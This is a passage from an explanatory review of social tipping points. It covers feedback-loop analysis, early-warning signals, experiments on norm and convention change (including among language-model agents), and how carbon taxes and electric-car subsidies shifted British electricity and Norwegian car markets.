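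Sato's fragility concerns whether a change is speeding up or slowing down, not how close the system is to a fold. In the cycling model with group persuasion, though, the two are related. At d = 0.5, the shortage of people left to persuade is enough on its own to keep the high-cycling state stable. Above about d = 0.89, stability also depends on the loop of people giving up. At d = 0.99, the reinforcing loop's strength is 1.98, and the two balancing loops' strengths are 1.21 and 0.99. The state therefore becomes fragile well before the fold at d = 1.

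### What the scores depend on

All these numbers describe a model, so they are only as good as its equations. They also depend on how the modeller draws the loops. Sato analysed a population that has outgrown its food supply and is shrinking back. The same equation for this population can be written in two ways. If it multiplies growth by a limiting factor, both loops are sufficient and neither dominates alone. If it subtracts deaths from births, the balancing loop dominates alone, even though the predicted population is the same at every moment.

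The paper that corrected Loops That Matter has a similar pair of models. Crowding raises deaths in one and reduces births in the other. Both produce the same population curve and shift at the same moment, but the loops' percentages differ. Eigenvalue analysis has a similar problem. According to Kampmann and Oliva, a loop's importance depends on which set of independent loops the analyst selects, and loops that cancel each other out by construction can still appear influential.

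Loops That Matter gives every loop a score of zero when nothing is changing. If cycling in a town were stable at 55 per cent, just short of the fold, the method would show no active loops. The modeller would have to disturb the model slightly to get scores. Eigenvalue analysis does work at equilibrium, which is an advantage when studying a society that has not tipped yet.

Loops That Matter also ignores influences from outside the loops. If AI systems in a model improve because of research that the model leaves out, the loop percentages will still add up to 100, even if that improvement drives most of the change. Loop Impact can include outside influences, so it is safer for such a model.

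### Critical slowing down

Early-warning signals don't require a diagram of loops. They rely on critical slowing down, in which a system recovers more slowly from small disturbances as it nears a fold, because the balancing loops outweigh the reinforcing loop by less and less. If the eigenvalue at the stable state is −λ, a disturbance shrinks in proportion to exp(−λt), so it loses about two-thirds of its size in 1/λ years.

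Slow recovery leaves two traces in data. Each year's value resembles the previous year's more closely, because the effect of last year's shock is still there. The correlation between successive years, or autocorrelation, is exp(−λ) for small random shocks. The shocks also pile up, so the variance rises in proportion to 1/λ if the shocks themselves stay the same size. For the cycling model with p = 4, this gives:

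| Rate of giving up, d | Reinforcing loop's share of total loop strength | Recovery time (years) | Autocorrelation | Variance, relative to d = 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 23 per cent | 0.4 | 0.09 | 1 |
| 0.90 | 41 per cent | 1.2 | 0.43 | 2.9 |
| 0.96 | 44 per cent | 2.1 | 0.62 | 5.0 |
| 0.99 | 47 per cent | 4.5 | 0.80 | 11 |

The second column connects the two approaches. At the fold, the reinforcing loop's share reaches exactly 50 per cent and the recovery time becomes infinite. So in this model, slow recovery indicates that the loops are nearly equal in strength, and an observer could detect the slow recovery without knowing what the loops are.

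The signals are hard to read. With 30 annual observations, the standard error of an autocorrelation of 0.62 or 0.80 is more than 0.1, so an observer could barely distinguish 30 years of data at d = 0.96 from 30 years at d = 0.99. Yet a chance collapse is far more likely at d = 0.99.

The signals also don't show what kind of threshold lies ahead, because recovery slows near a transcritical threshold too. In the town with only one-to-one persuasion (a = 1), the recovery time at d = 0.99 is 100 years, far longer than any in the table, but crossing the threshold only reduces cycling from 1 per cent to zero. The signals can also miss real collapses, because noise-induced tipping can happen without prior slowing, and rate-induced tipping can happen before slower recovery has had time to show in the data.

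### The record in social systems

One apparent success comes from archaeology. Downey, Haas and Shennan (2016), in *European Neolithic societies showed early warning signals of population collapse*, estimated the populations of early farming societies from the number of radiocarbon dates in each period. In seven of nine regions, autocorrelation and variance rose before the population collapsed. The study covers only societies that collapsed, so it cannot show how often the same signals appear as false alarms in societies that did not.

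Selecting systems because they crashed can even create false warning signals. In *Early warning signals and the prosecutor's fallacy* (2012), Boettiger and Hastings simulated populations that were not approaching any threshold and selected those that crashed by chance. These often showed the statistical signs of an approaching threshold, because a run of bad luck that ends in a crash looks like a slow recovery.

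Financial markets provide long and frequent records, but the results are discouraging. In *Lack of Critical Slowing Down Suggests that Financial Meltdowns Are Not Critical Transitions*, Guttal, Raghavendra and colleagues (2016) looked for rising variance and critical slowing down before major crashes in three American and two European stock indices. Variance rose before the crashes, but they did not find critical slowing down. They conclude that growing shocks probably pushed markets into crashes while they were still far from a threshold, and warn that rising variance can give false alarms. A regulator who watched only the variance would have had some warning but would have misunderstood the cause. Changing a parameter to move the market away from a fold would have helped little if the problem was the size of the shocks.

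Norms and political influence are harder to monitor than stock prices. Surveys usually run once a year or less often, and their sampling error adds variance. A change in a question's wording can look like a shock. Early-warning signals may therefore justify a closer look at a social system, but a government cannot use them to determine where to set a tax.

### Measuring two social loops

Researchers can't compare the strength of two social loops using only a history of the stock they act on. In the cycling town at d = 0.99, the yearly count of cyclists would stay at around 55 per cent of commuters, even though new and returning cyclists equal to 54 per cent of all commuters start each year and as many stop. Researchers would need to count those who start and those who stop separately.

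They would also need to know how both numbers respond when only the share of cyclists changes. Ordinary data rarely show this, because a new cycle path or a rise in petrol prices affects both recruitment and the share of cyclists. Researchers could lend bicycles to people in randomly chosen neighbourhoods and track which of their neighbours start or stop cycling. The experiment would have to include neighbourhoods with few cyclists and with many, since the strength of the loop depends on the share of cyclists, and run long enough to capture any delays.

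Even good estimates may not settle which loop is stronger. At d = 0.99, the reinforcing loop has a strength of 1.98 and the balancing loops have a combined strength of 2.20. If researchers measured each side with a standard error of 10 per cent, the estimated difference of 0.22 would have a standard error of 0.30, so they could not say with any confidence which side was stronger. At d = 0.5, the same relative errors would leave no doubt. Measurement is least conclusive close to the threshold, where a small tax or subsidy could make the most difference.

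For AI and human influence, the stock might be the share of an organisation's decisions that people still make. Researchers would have to record when organisations hand decisions to AI and when they take them back, and estimate how each responds to that share while the price and ability of AI systems stay constant. Both have changed so fast that few periods would be comparable. Political resistance is even harder to include because it works through laws and elections, with delays of years.

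Schoenberg, Hayward, Sato, Abram and their colleagues tested loop analysis on models of epidemics, yeast, factories, product adoption, lakes and coral reefs. None of these models includes AI. Kulveit and colleagues describe the loops of gradual disempowerment in words, without the equations needed to calculate a score. A modeller who supplied the equations would have to decide, for example, whether lost skills and lost bargaining power form one loop or two, and that choice could change which loop appears to dominate.

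## Critical mass in norms and conventions

Experimenters can isolate a social feedback loop by setting up small societies and changing one thing at a time, which is rarely possible with ordinary data. Conventions suit this approach because they spread through a simple reinforcing loop, in which each person who adopts a new behaviour makes it safer or more rewarding for the next. The critical mass is the share of a population that must adopt the behaviour before the rest follow.

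### A riot that depends on one person

In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), the sociologist Mark Granovetter showed how much can depend on a single person. He imagined 100 people in a square, each with a different threshold from 0 to 99. The threshold is the number of others who must be rioting before that person joins. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, which prompts the person with threshold 1 to join. Those two prompt the person with threshold 2, and eventually all 100 riot.

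Suppose the person with threshold 1 had a threshold of 2 instead. Someone still breaks a window, but nobody will join a lone rioter, so the riot ends there. The average threshold has risen only from 49.5 to 49.51. As Granovetter points out, newspapers would report a crowd of radicals in the first case and one troublemaker among law-abiding citizens in the second.

The same calculation works for any crowd:

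r(t + 1) = F(r(t))

Here r(t) is the share of people rioting at step t, and F(x) is the share whose threshold is x or less. The riot stops growing when F(r) = r. Granovetter also tried thresholds that follow a bell curve with an average of 25. When the standard deviation is below about 12.2, at most about six people riot. Just above that value, the low equilibrium disappears in a fold bifurcation, and nearly everyone riots.

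Surveys of attitudes are therefore a poor basis for forecasting such events, because they usually report averages, while the outcome depends on the exact spread of thresholds, including any gap near the bottom. Even a perfect survey of a city may not predict what a particular crowd will do. If crowds of 100 form at random in a city where thresholds are spread evenly, about half will produce one rioter or none, because by chance they have no one with the lowest threshold or no one with the next lowest.

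Real crowds are probably less fragile than this, because people don't follow their thresholds exactly. Macy and Evtushenko (2020) found that a little randomness in individual behaviour can make the collective outcome more predictable. In Granovetter's second crowd, for example, one of the two people with threshold 2 might join the window-breaker on a whim. The other would then follow, and the riot would spread to all 100. Whims are less likely to have this effect when the gap in thresholds is wider.

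Granovetter adapted the idea of a threshold from the economist Thomas Schelling, who had used it to explain residential segregation. In Schelling's models, people leave a neighbourhood once enough others of their own colour have left. Schelling later applied similar models to seminar attendance, jaywalking and bank runs. According to *Notes for a history of the critical mass model*, his main finding was that the same preferences may allow several equilibria.

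### Overturning a convention in the laboratory

*Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (Centola, Becker and colleagues, 2018) tested whether a critical mass exists among real people. The researchers recruited 194 people online and randomly assigned them to ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, group members met in random pairs, saw a picture of a face and typed a name for it at the same time. Each player earned 10 cents if the names matched and lost 10 cents if they differed. Players saw only their own and their partner's choices and did not know the group's size. Every group soon settled on one name.

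A committed minority working for the researchers then tried to change the established name by typing a different one in every round, whatever their partners did. In five groups, the minority made up 21 per cent of members or less and failed. By the final round, only 6 per cent of the other players, on average, were using the new name. In the other five groups, the minority made up 25 to 31 per cent of members and won over between 72 and 100 per cent of the other players. In one pair of groups, a single extra committed person made the difference between failure and success.

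The experiment is good evidence that a threshold existed in this game, but it used only ten small groups, none with a minority between 21 and 25 per cent, so the threshold's precise location is unknown. Centola and colleagues do not expect 25 per cent to hold for conventions in general.

### What moves the critical mass

Their explanation is a model in which people use whichever name they have met most often in their last M encounters. With M at about 12, it correctly predicted some 80 per cent of players' choices. Wyse, Foxall and Tyson (2025), in *Tipping to Climate Action*, give an equation for the same kind of model in a large population. If C is the committed share and r is the share of encounters in which a speaker uses the new name, then the population settles where

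r = C + (1 − C) Φ(r)

Φ(r) is the probability that the new name makes up most of a person's memory. If people remember three encounters, at least two of the three must have featured the new name, so Φ(r) = 3r² − 2r³. The equation then has three solutions. One is r = 1, where everyone uses the new name. The others are

r = (1 ± √(1 − 8C/(1 − C)))/4

and they exist only if C is no more than one-ninth. Just below that share, the new name accounts for a quarter of use at most. Just above it, the old convention has no stable state left, and everyone ends up using the new name.

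With longer memories, a few chance encounters in a row no longer convert anyone, so the critical mass rises. Payoffs matter as well. If a match on the new name pays twice as much, people should switch once it makes up a third of their recent encounters instead of half. The same equation gives these values, which fit the simulations that Centola and colleagues ran for some of the same cases:

| Encounters remembered | Pay for matching on the new name, relative to the old | Critical mass |
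|---|---|---|
| 3 | The same | 11 per cent |
| 12 | The same | 24 per cent |
| 100 | The same | About 40 per cent |
| 12 | Twice as much | Just under 10 per cent |
| 12 | Half as much | About 43 per cent |

In this model, a change in payoffs can shrink the critical mass but cannot overturn the convention alone. Someone still has to start using a new name, because a name that nobody else uses never produces a match, however large the payoff for matching.

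Network structure had a smaller effect in the simulations. When each person interacted with only ten others in a population of 1,000, the critical mass fell slightly but stayed above 20 per cent. Network structure may matter more when people meet in groups. *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (2026) cites work on committed minorities in which the critical mass depended on how group encounters were structured.

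As these influences would suggest, reviews report a wide range of values for the critical mass. *Social tipping processes for sustainability* (Winkelmann, Donges and colleagues, 2020) mentions 20 to 30 per cent, and *Social Tipping Points* (Tavoni and Pizziol) gives 10 to 40 per cent. Some observational studies have suggested that minorities as small as 0.3 per cent set off large changes in language and society. These observational figures are hard to compare with experimental ones because the studies did not hold payoffs constant.

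### Abandoning a norm that has become costly

In *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments*, Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler (2020) studied norms that have become harmful, unlike the naming game, where no name is better than another. They placed 1,020 students in 54 societies, most with 20 members. In each period, the students met in random pairs and chose blue or green. At first everyone earned more from blue, so blue became the norm. Each student then had some chance in every period of coming to prefer green, and everyone knew this. Eventually, nearly all would have been better off if their society had changed to green.

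Students who chose a different colour from their partner paid a penalty, which was larger the more people in the society chose the partner's colour. The first to switch therefore lost the most. If b is the gain from choosing the preferred colour and p is the maximum penalty, switching pays immediately once the share of people who have switched reaches

tipping threshold = 0.5 − 0.5 × b/p

When half the society has switched, both colours carry the same expected penalty. The gain b makes switching worthwhile somewhat earlier.

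The researchers planted no committed minority, so a society could reach this threshold only if enough students switched at a loss, in the hope that others would follow. In simulations, enough people did so when the threshold was below about 35 per cent, but rarely when it was higher. This figure describes how high a threshold volunteers can reach without outside help, so it is not comparable to Centola's 25 per cent.

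| Condition | Tipping threshold | Societies that abandoned blue |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 43 per cent | 0 of 6 |
| Larger gain from green | 30 per cent | 6 of 6 |
| Smaller penalty | 23 per cent | 5 of 6 |
| Students set the penalty themselves | 40 per cent on average | 1 of 6 |
| Reward for the four earliest and most persistent supporters of the winning colour | 43 per cent | 3 of 6 |
| Opinion poll | 43 per cent | 5 of 6 |
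| Public information about preferences | 43 per cent | 4 of 6 |
| Smaller society | 43 per cent | 3 of 6 |
| Faster feedback on others' choices | 43 per cent | 1 of 6 |

The model correctly predicted the outcome in 23 of the 24 societies in the first four conditions. The researchers had estimated some of its parameters from the same experiment, but the model also did well when they estimated those parameters from half of the conditions and used it to predict the rest. The 35 per cent figure is less certain, since no condition with a fixed threshold fell between 30 and 43 per cent.

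Most societies with the poll or the public information tipped, although neither changed the gain or the penalty. (VoxEU's *social tipping points and forecasting norm change*, a later summary by the same researchers, counts ten successes out of 12 for these two conditions instead of nine.) Students who learned that others also wanted green had more reason to expect others to switch too. Faster feedback did not help, probably because would-be pioneers quickly saw that most people were still choosing blue.

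### Conventions among language models

Language models can also form conventions and give them up under pressure from a minority. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) had copies of the same model play a naming game with single letters as names. Players earned 100 points for a match and lost 50 for a mismatch. They tested four models from 2023 and 2024 in groups of 24, or 48 for Llama 3. All four settled on shared conventions without being told to agree as a group.

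The researchers then started groups with full agreement on one of two letters and added agents that always used the other. The critical mass ranged from 2 per cent for Llama 3, or one agent out of 48, to 67 per cent for Llama 2. Groups of Llama 3.1 abandoned one of the letters without any committed agents, and their agreement on the other letter then remained stable.

The main reason is that the models treat the letters differently once they have some experience. In their first round, Llama 3.1 agents chose Q and M about equally often. By the third, they chose M 56 per cent of the time. This happened because agents that had failed to match with M and then with Q went back to M 85 per cent of the time, while those that had failed with Q and then with M went back to Q only 45 per cent. Each use of M then made further use more likely. A test of single agents without any history would have missed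 this bias. Some of the variation between models may come from the set-up, since the Llama 3 agents remembered only three encounters and the others five.

Follow-up work suggests that the thresholds persist in large populations. *Indirect tipping* (2026) extended the experiments to populations of up to 10,000 agents, using other models such as Qwen and Phi. It reports that as populations grew, chance mattered less and the critical mass approached the value predicted by equations for very large populations. Simulated agents also allow far more repetition than human groups do. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (2026) ran each minority size 200 times and defined the critical mass as the smallest share that succeeds in at least half the runs.

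None of this shows where the threshold lies for people. *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* cites assessments that language models are inconsistent and biased in social simulations. Ashery and colleagues do not treat their agents as stand-ins for people either, and they leave mixed groups of people and models to future research.

### When change does not spill over

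Charles Efferson, Sonja Vogt and Ernst Fehr argue that ordinary differences between people can severely limit spillover, which is change among people a campaign did not reach directly. Suppose that in a population of 100, 30 people have thresholds from 0 to 29, where a threshold is the number of others who must change before that person does. The other 70 have a threshold of 60. The 30 willing people change without a campaign, and then the process stops. A campaign that recruits these 30 achieves nothing extra. If it instead recruits 30 of the reluctant people, 60 people have changed and the rest follow. If it recruits at random, it needs about 43 people to get the same result. The critical mass therefore depends on whom the campaign recruits, and real campaigns often start with the people who are easiest to persuade.

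Costs and attitudes to fairness can make the outcome even less certain. According to *Tipping pro-environmental norm diffusion at scale* (2021), the same intervention may tip a population, have little effect or cause a backlash, depending on how preferences vary and how much the new behaviour costs.

Variation can also promote tipping. In Granovetter's bell-curve example, increasing the variation raises the number of rioters from six to nearly 100, and in Andreoni and colleagues' simulations, more varied societies were somewhat more likely to change. Where variation hinders tipping, Efferson, Vogt and Fehr suggest recruiting a representative sample instead of the most willing people. This makes spillover more likely, but each recruit will probably be harder to persuade.

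Group identity is a harder obstacle to changing a norm. In *Group Identities Make Fragile Tipping Points*, Ehret and colleagues ran a coordination game around the 2020 American elections. Once a group had settled on a choice, the researchers changed the payoffs of half its members to favour the opposite one. Groups whose options had neutral labels moved quickly to a new norm. Groups whose options carried partisan political images formed their first norm faster, even though the images didn't affect earnings, but the same change in payoffs largely failed to move them to a new one.

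Because the neutral groups did tip, a policymaker could try to separate the behaviour from the identity before changing any payoffs. This may work for a new technology that isn't yet associated with a political party. It is much harder once politicians have taken sides, and organised opponents may try to maintain the link. As Tavoni and Pizziol note, researchers have yet to establish what is likely to happen when two committed minorities push in opposite directions.

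### Recruiting people and changing payoffs

Centola and colleagues varied the number of committed people and kept the payoffs fixed. Their result supports policies that recruit enough people to act as examples. In the model, such a policy can be temporary, because once everyone remembers only the new name, the convention lasts even if the committed minority leaves. The experiment did not test this, since the minority stayed until the end.

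Andreoni and colleagues' experiment is closer to a tax or subsidy, because they changed the payoffs for everyone and let pioneers come forward. The success rate rose from none of six societies to 11 of 12, but the changes in payoffs were large. By their formula, the gain from switching is 0.14 times the maximum penalty at a threshold of 43 per cent, 0.40 times at 30 per cent and 0.54 times at 23 per cent, so they roughly tripled or quadrupled the ratio. Even reaching the supposed cut-off of 35 per cent would require more than doubling it. The experiment shows that payoffs can determine whether a norm survives, but not that a small change in them is enough.

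Who receives the money also matters. The reward for early and persistent supporters produced a group of pioneers in every society, but only half of the societies tipped. It did not reward the slightly more cautious people who had to follow. A subsidy that only pioneers can claim may therefore have much the same limits as recruiting a minority that is too small.

People can also undo a change in payoffs. When students could set the penalty themselves, those who still preferred blue chose high penalties. Many who preferred green then did the same, to avoid the losses of a transition. Penalties rose over time, and five of the six societies stayed with a norm that nearly everyone wanted to leave. If a government lowers the official penalty for breaking a norm, people may likewise raise the informal one.

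## Taxes and subsidies that move a price past a threshold

Prices can have a sharper effect than penalties for breaking a norm. Many buyers take the cheaper of two similar products, so when an old product and a new one cost nearly the same, a modest tax or subsidy can shift a large share of sales from one to the other. Sharpe and Lenton (2021), in *Upward-scaling tipping cascades to meet climate goals*, argue that governments have triggered tipping points this way in British electricity and Norwegian car sales. Both markets changed fast, but it is less clear that a reinforcing loop drove the change or that the policies were small.

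### Switches and loops

Suppose car buyers differ in how much extra they would pay for an electric car, and the amounts follow a bell curve with an average of zero and a standard deviation of £2,000. If the electric car costs £4,000 more than a petrol one, about 2 per cent of buyers choose it. The share rises to 16 per cent if the gap is £2,000 and 50 per cent if the prices are equal. A £2,000 subsidy therefore adds 14 percentage points to the share if the gap is £4,000 and 34 points if it is £2,000.

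The more alike buyers are, the more their response to the subsidy looks like a threshold. But the example has no feedback loop. When the subsidy ends, buyers face the same two prices as before and sales return to their old level.

Feedback loops arise because adoption has lasting effects. For example, manufacturers get better at making a product as they make more of it, and a common rule of thumb is that costs fall by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles. If that percentage is 20, a product that costs 25 per cent more than its rival matches the rival's cost after one doubling.

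Whether learning can sustain growth also depends on how buyers respond. At this learning rate, 1 per cent more cumulative production reduces costs by about 0.32 per cent. If each 1 per cent price cut raises sales by 5 per cent, the loop gain is about 1.6, which is enough for growth to sustain itself. But for a country that buys only 1 per cent of the world's output, the gain from its own purchases is about 0.016. Such a country can close the price gap with a subsidy and wait for costs to fall, but most of the purchases that lower costs have to come from the rest of the world.

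Infrastructure and politics add further feedback loops. More electric cars make chargers more profitable, and more chargers make electric cars more useful. A growing industry also creates jobs, and Sharpe and Lenton point out that a later government may then be unable to withdraw support.

| Step | Type of effect | What happens after repeal |
|---|---|---|
| A tax or subsidy closes the price gap | One-off change in a parameter | The gap reopens, unless costs have fallen meanwhile |
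| Buyers switch to the cheaper product | One-off response, possibly steep | They switch back if the old product is still available |
| Manufacturers learn and expand | Reinforcing loop | Most of the cost reduction remains |
| Chargers and other infrastructure spread | Reinforcing loop | The infrastructure remains while it pays for its upkeep |
| The new industry gains political influence | Reinforcing loop | The industry may prevent repeal |
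| Owners close old plants | Hard to reverse, but not a loop | The plants stay closed |

Few markets start out close to a threshold. *Operationalising positive tipping points towards global sustainability* (Lenton, Benson and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes the small trigger from the earlier work of bringing a system near its tipping point, such as reducing prices or improving performance.

### British coal

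Britain's carbon price support is a tax on the fossil fuels that power stations burn. The government introduced it in April 2013 because permits in the EU's emissions trading system were cheap. The rate was £4.96 per tonne of carbon dioxide in the first year, £9.55 in the second and about £18 from April 2015 (Leroutier 2021, *Carbon Pricing and Power Sector Decarbonisation*). Between 2012 and 2017, coal's share of electricity generation fell from 40 to 7 per cent, and the power sector's emissions fell by 57 per cent.

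Electricity markets call on power stations in order of running cost, cheapest first. Coal emits more than gas for the same amount of electricity, so a carbon price raises its cost more. The two fuels swap places in the order at a carbon price of

switching price = (fuel cost of gas power − fuel cost of coal power) / (emissions of coal power − emissions of gas power)

British coal-fired power stations emitted about 0.89 tonnes of CO2 per megawatt-hour, and a typical gas-fired station emits about 0.4. If gas fuel costs £10 more per megawatt-hour than coal, the switching price, the carbon price above which gas is cheaper to run, is about £20 a tonne. Coal therefore runs first at a carbon price of £19, and gas at £22. According to Sharpe and Lenton, Britain's total carbon price was above the switching price between late 2015 and 2018.

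The tax was moderate rather than small. At £18 a tonne, it added about £9 per megawatt-hour to coal's cost relative to gas. In 2016, British generators paid about five times the carbon price of competitors elsewhere in the EU, which implies a total of roughly £22.50 a tonne against £4.50. The switch from coal to gas also depended on fuel prices. If gas had cost £15 more than coal instead of £10, the switching price would have been about £31 a tonne, and the same tax would have left coal cheaper.

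The swap involved no feedback loop, and it would have reversed if coal had become cheaper again while the stations were still standing. It became permanent because stations that ran for fewer hours earned less, and their owners closed them. Closures don't obviously reinforce each other either, because when one coal station closes, the remaining ones tend to get more business. This differs from the bundle of fibres that Krueger and colleagues describe, which can fail in a cascade because each fibre that breaks puts more load on the rest.

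Leroutier estimated the effect of the tax by comparing Britain with a "synthetic UK", a weighted combination of other European countries that had followed a similar path before 2013. Britain's emissions in 2013–17 were on average 20 to 26 per cent lower than the synthetic UK's, a total reduction of 143 to 191 million tonnes. The higher figures attribute the whole difference to the tax, while the lower ones exclude the estimated effects of other British policies, including a subsidy for converting coal stations to burn wood and other biomass. New contracts for renewable energy accounted for little of the fall, because few of the projects were running by 2017.

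The effect of European air-quality rules is harder to separate from that of the tax. The rules allowed some old stations to avoid emission limits if they ran for no more than 20,000 hours from 2008 and closed by the end of 2015. Leroutier attributes about a third of the lower estimate to stations that were already at risk under these rules and that the tax made more likely to close. Another third came from other closures, and the last third from surviving stations that cut their emissions, probably by switching from coal to gas. So roughly two-thirds of the reduction came from closures and would have been hard to reverse.

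The size of the effect remains uncertain. Leroutier cites two other studies that found smaller emissions cuts. Abrell and colleagues estimated only 26 million tonnes in 2013–16, and Gugler and colleagues 38.6 million in 2013–15. Both studies looked at short-term effects and so left out most closures, but this may not explain the whole difference. The synthetic UK is also based on only eight years of data from before the tax, although a check using less precise data going back to 1990 gave a similar result.

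Coal has supplied 2 per cent or less of Britain's electricity since 2019, according to Euronews (2024). The think tank Ember lists other causes of coal's decline, including a 2025 deadline for ending coal power and support for offshore wind (Euronews, 2024). The last coal station, Ratcliffe-on-Soar, closed in September 2024 (Lempriere, Evans and colleagues, 2024, *How the UK became the first G7 country to phase out coal*).

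In April 2026, the government told Parliament that it would end the tax, carbon price support, in April 2028 because the tax "has done its job" (Hansard, *Written Statements*, 2026). Coal is unlikely to return, but its absence will not show that it would lose without a carbon price, because Britain's own emissions trading system will remain. ICAP's *UK abolishes Carbon Price Support for power sector* gives that system's minimum auction price as £28 a tonne, and permits traded near £49 when the government announced the repeal, according to ESG News' *UK To Scrap Carbon Tax On Power By 2028*. Both figures are higher in cash terms than the total carbon price of 2016.

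### Norwegian electric cars

Norway has exempted electric cars from its purchase tax since the 1990s and from its 25 per cent value-added tax since 2001. The value-added tax exemption alone lets an electric car that costs 25 per cent more before tax sell for the same price as a petrol car. Electric cars made up 54 per cent of new car sales in 2020, according to The Independent. Positive News' *Four positive tipping points that could trigger unstoppable change* later put the share at 90 per cent, including plug-in hybrids.

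Sharpe and Lenton compared 18 European countries by the monthly cost of owning an electric car relative to a petrol or diesel one. Electric cars' market share rose steeply where their cost advantage was largest. They conclude that Norway, with a policy "somewhat stronger" than other countries', achieved a disproportionately large result. But the steepness depends heavily on Norway, whose market share was more than ten times that of almost any other country. Norway also had many other policies favouring electric cars. As the bell-curve example shows, a steep curve like this can arise without any feedback.

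Britain, by comparison, paid a quarter of the price of an electric car from 2011, up to £5,000. Geels and Ayoub (2023), in *A socio-technical transition perspective on positive tipping points in climate change mitigation*, note that electric cars cost more than ordinary ones even with the subsidy. The early buyers were mostly affluent enthusiasts, and the number of electric cars on British roads only started to rise sharply in about 2019. This fits the idea that a subsidy has much more effect once it closes the price gap completely, though the two countries differ in many other ways.

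Norway already had large tax breaks for electric cars before sales took off in the 2010s, but the cars themselves had since improved. Geels and Ayoub report that the price of battery packs fell by 89 per cent between 2010 and 2020, and that the average range of battery-electric cars almost tripled between 2010 and 2021. The tax breaks lowered the threshold of quality and price that an electric car had to meet, and worldwide progress in batteries then brought cars past it. The same tax breaks would probably have achieved little with the cars of 2001.

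Sharpe and Lenton say that Norway's shift was reversible, because petrol cars would become more attractive again if the government withdrew its support. They expect a second, more durable tipping point when electric cars cost no more than petrol ones without any tax or subsidy. Norway began a partial test in 2023, when it started charging value-added tax on the part of an electric car's price above 500,000 kroner. The electric share of sales has continued to rise, but petrol cars still face heavy taxes, so this does not show what would happen if the government withdrew all its support.

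The two policies also affect government budgets differently as they succeed. Britain taxed the product it wanted to get rid of, so revenue fell as the tax worked. The Treasury expects that revenue to decline significantly as the grid gets cleaner, according to a ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament's *Carbon Emissions* (2026). Norway exempted the product it wanted to promote, so each additional electric car made the exemption more expensive. This creates a balancing loop, because the rising expense puts pressure on the government to end the exemption. A government that uses an exemption therefore needs the learning loop to reduce prices before it runs out of money or loses patience with the policy.

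### Loops that drive and resist adoption

Geels and Ayoub studied offshore wind in Britain and electric cars in Britain and worldwide. They traced seven loops that can speed up the spread of a technology:

| Who or what the loop connects | How it works |
|---|---|
| Users and technology | More users lead to lower costs and better products, which attract more users |
| Firms, technology and users | Sales encourage firms to invest, which improves the product |
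| Firms and policymakers | Growing firms lobby for support that helps them grow |
| Policymakers, technology and users | Policymakers see results and adjust their support |
| Users and the wider public | Visible use makes the technology familiar and more desirable |
| The wider public and technology | Improvements bring favourable publicity, which attracts support and investment |
| The wider public and policymakers | Public pressure leads to policies, which policymakers then promote |

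In 2009, the British government doubled the support for each unit of electricity from offshore wind, giving developers a premium of about £100 per megawatt-hour for 20 years. Construction accelerated, although firms still doubted that offshore wind could cover its own costs. As firms gained experience, turbines got bigger and lenders charged less. The guaranteed price that developers bid for in government auctions fell by 68 per cent between 2015 and 2022. Firms began to see a mass market only between 2015 and 2017. Offshore wind's share of British electricity rose from 0.4 per cent in 2009 to 11 per cent in 2021.

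With electric cars, the order was reversed. Carmakers and British policymakers committed to them between 2015 and 2017, before the number of electric cars rose sharply. Geels and Ayoub think that wind power could spread faster because a turbine feeds into an existing grid, whereas electric cars also needed chargers, new factories and new habits. Wind companies were newcomers that lobbied for stronger climate policy, while established carmakers lobbied for delay even as they developed electric models.

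In some of these loops, the tax or subsidy rate is hard to treat as a parameter. If policymakers raise a subsidy because early results look promising, the rate is part of the loop, and treating the subsidy as an outside cause and adoption as its effect is misleading.

The study shows that the loops plausibly operated, but not how strong they were. Much of the evidence is newspaper counts, company reports and the order of events. Geels and Ayoub also picked two technologies that had taken off, so they cannot say how often the same loops were present in technologies that failed.

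Sibel Eker, Charlie Wilson and their colleagues pay more attention to resistance to change. At a workshop of the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA), a research institute in Austria, they and other experts diagrammed the feedback loops in energy, finance, cities, education and social norms. *System Dynamics of Social Tipping Processes* (Eker, Wilson and colleagues, 2022), the workshop's report, describes many reinforcing loops, but also loops that could hold change back.

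In one financial reinforcing loop, demand for fossil fuels raises the expected value of fossil fuel assets, which attracts investment and increases supply. This loop can lock fossil fuels in or speed up their decline, depending on the direction of the first push. A credible carbon price can push downwards, because investors who believe the price will last demand a higher return for financing fossil fuels. This may explain what happened to British coal stations, though Leroutier did not measure investors' expectations.

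*Harnessing social tipping dynamics* (Eker, Wilson and colleagues, 2024) develops the diagrams further and describes a balancing loop that works through advertising and lobbying. Opposition to fossil fuels leads to restrictions, the industry responds by promoting its products, and opposition weakens. In a rival reinforcing loop, politicians adopt more polarizing language to appeal to the growing number of people who support fossil fuels, which strengthens that support. A tax that starts a loop in favour of clean energy may therefore also start one against the tax.

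The individual links in the diagrams are based on empirical studies, but the diagrams do not include the strengths of the loops, so they cannot show which loops will dominate. Eker and colleagues recommend collecting data over time and building simulations to find out.

### Is "tipping point" the right term?

Many writers have concluded that they found a tipping point only because a change was fast. Manjana Milkoreit, a leading critic of this habit, warned in a 2023 review that researchers overuse the term. According to Geels and Ayoub, she worries that scholars' wish to offer hope about the climate may make their work less rigorous. Robert Kopp and colleagues argued in *Nature Climate Change* in 2024 that the term groups very different processes and can confuse people about what action to take. They recommend more specific language.

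The evidence supports part of this criticism. Eker and colleagues (2024) examined 36 articles on social tipping and found that at least half covered a single system, looked only at reinforcing loops, or presented their evidence as narrative. *Automated Detection and Structuring of Social Tipping Point Evidence* (Perera, Abaeiani and colleagues, 2026) summarizes two further objections. Hodbod and colleagues require a case study to show the feedback mechanism as well as the speed of change, and Riekhof and colleagues point out that a tipping point may appear or disappear depending on the period studied.

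British coal illustrates both objections. Coal supplied more than 70 per cent of Britain's electricity around 1990 and had lost some 30 percentage points of that share before the tax began, so the apparently sudden drop between 2012 and 2017 continued a longer decline. Leroutier's comparison is good evidence that the tax hastened the rest of the decline, but it does not identify a reinforcing loop.

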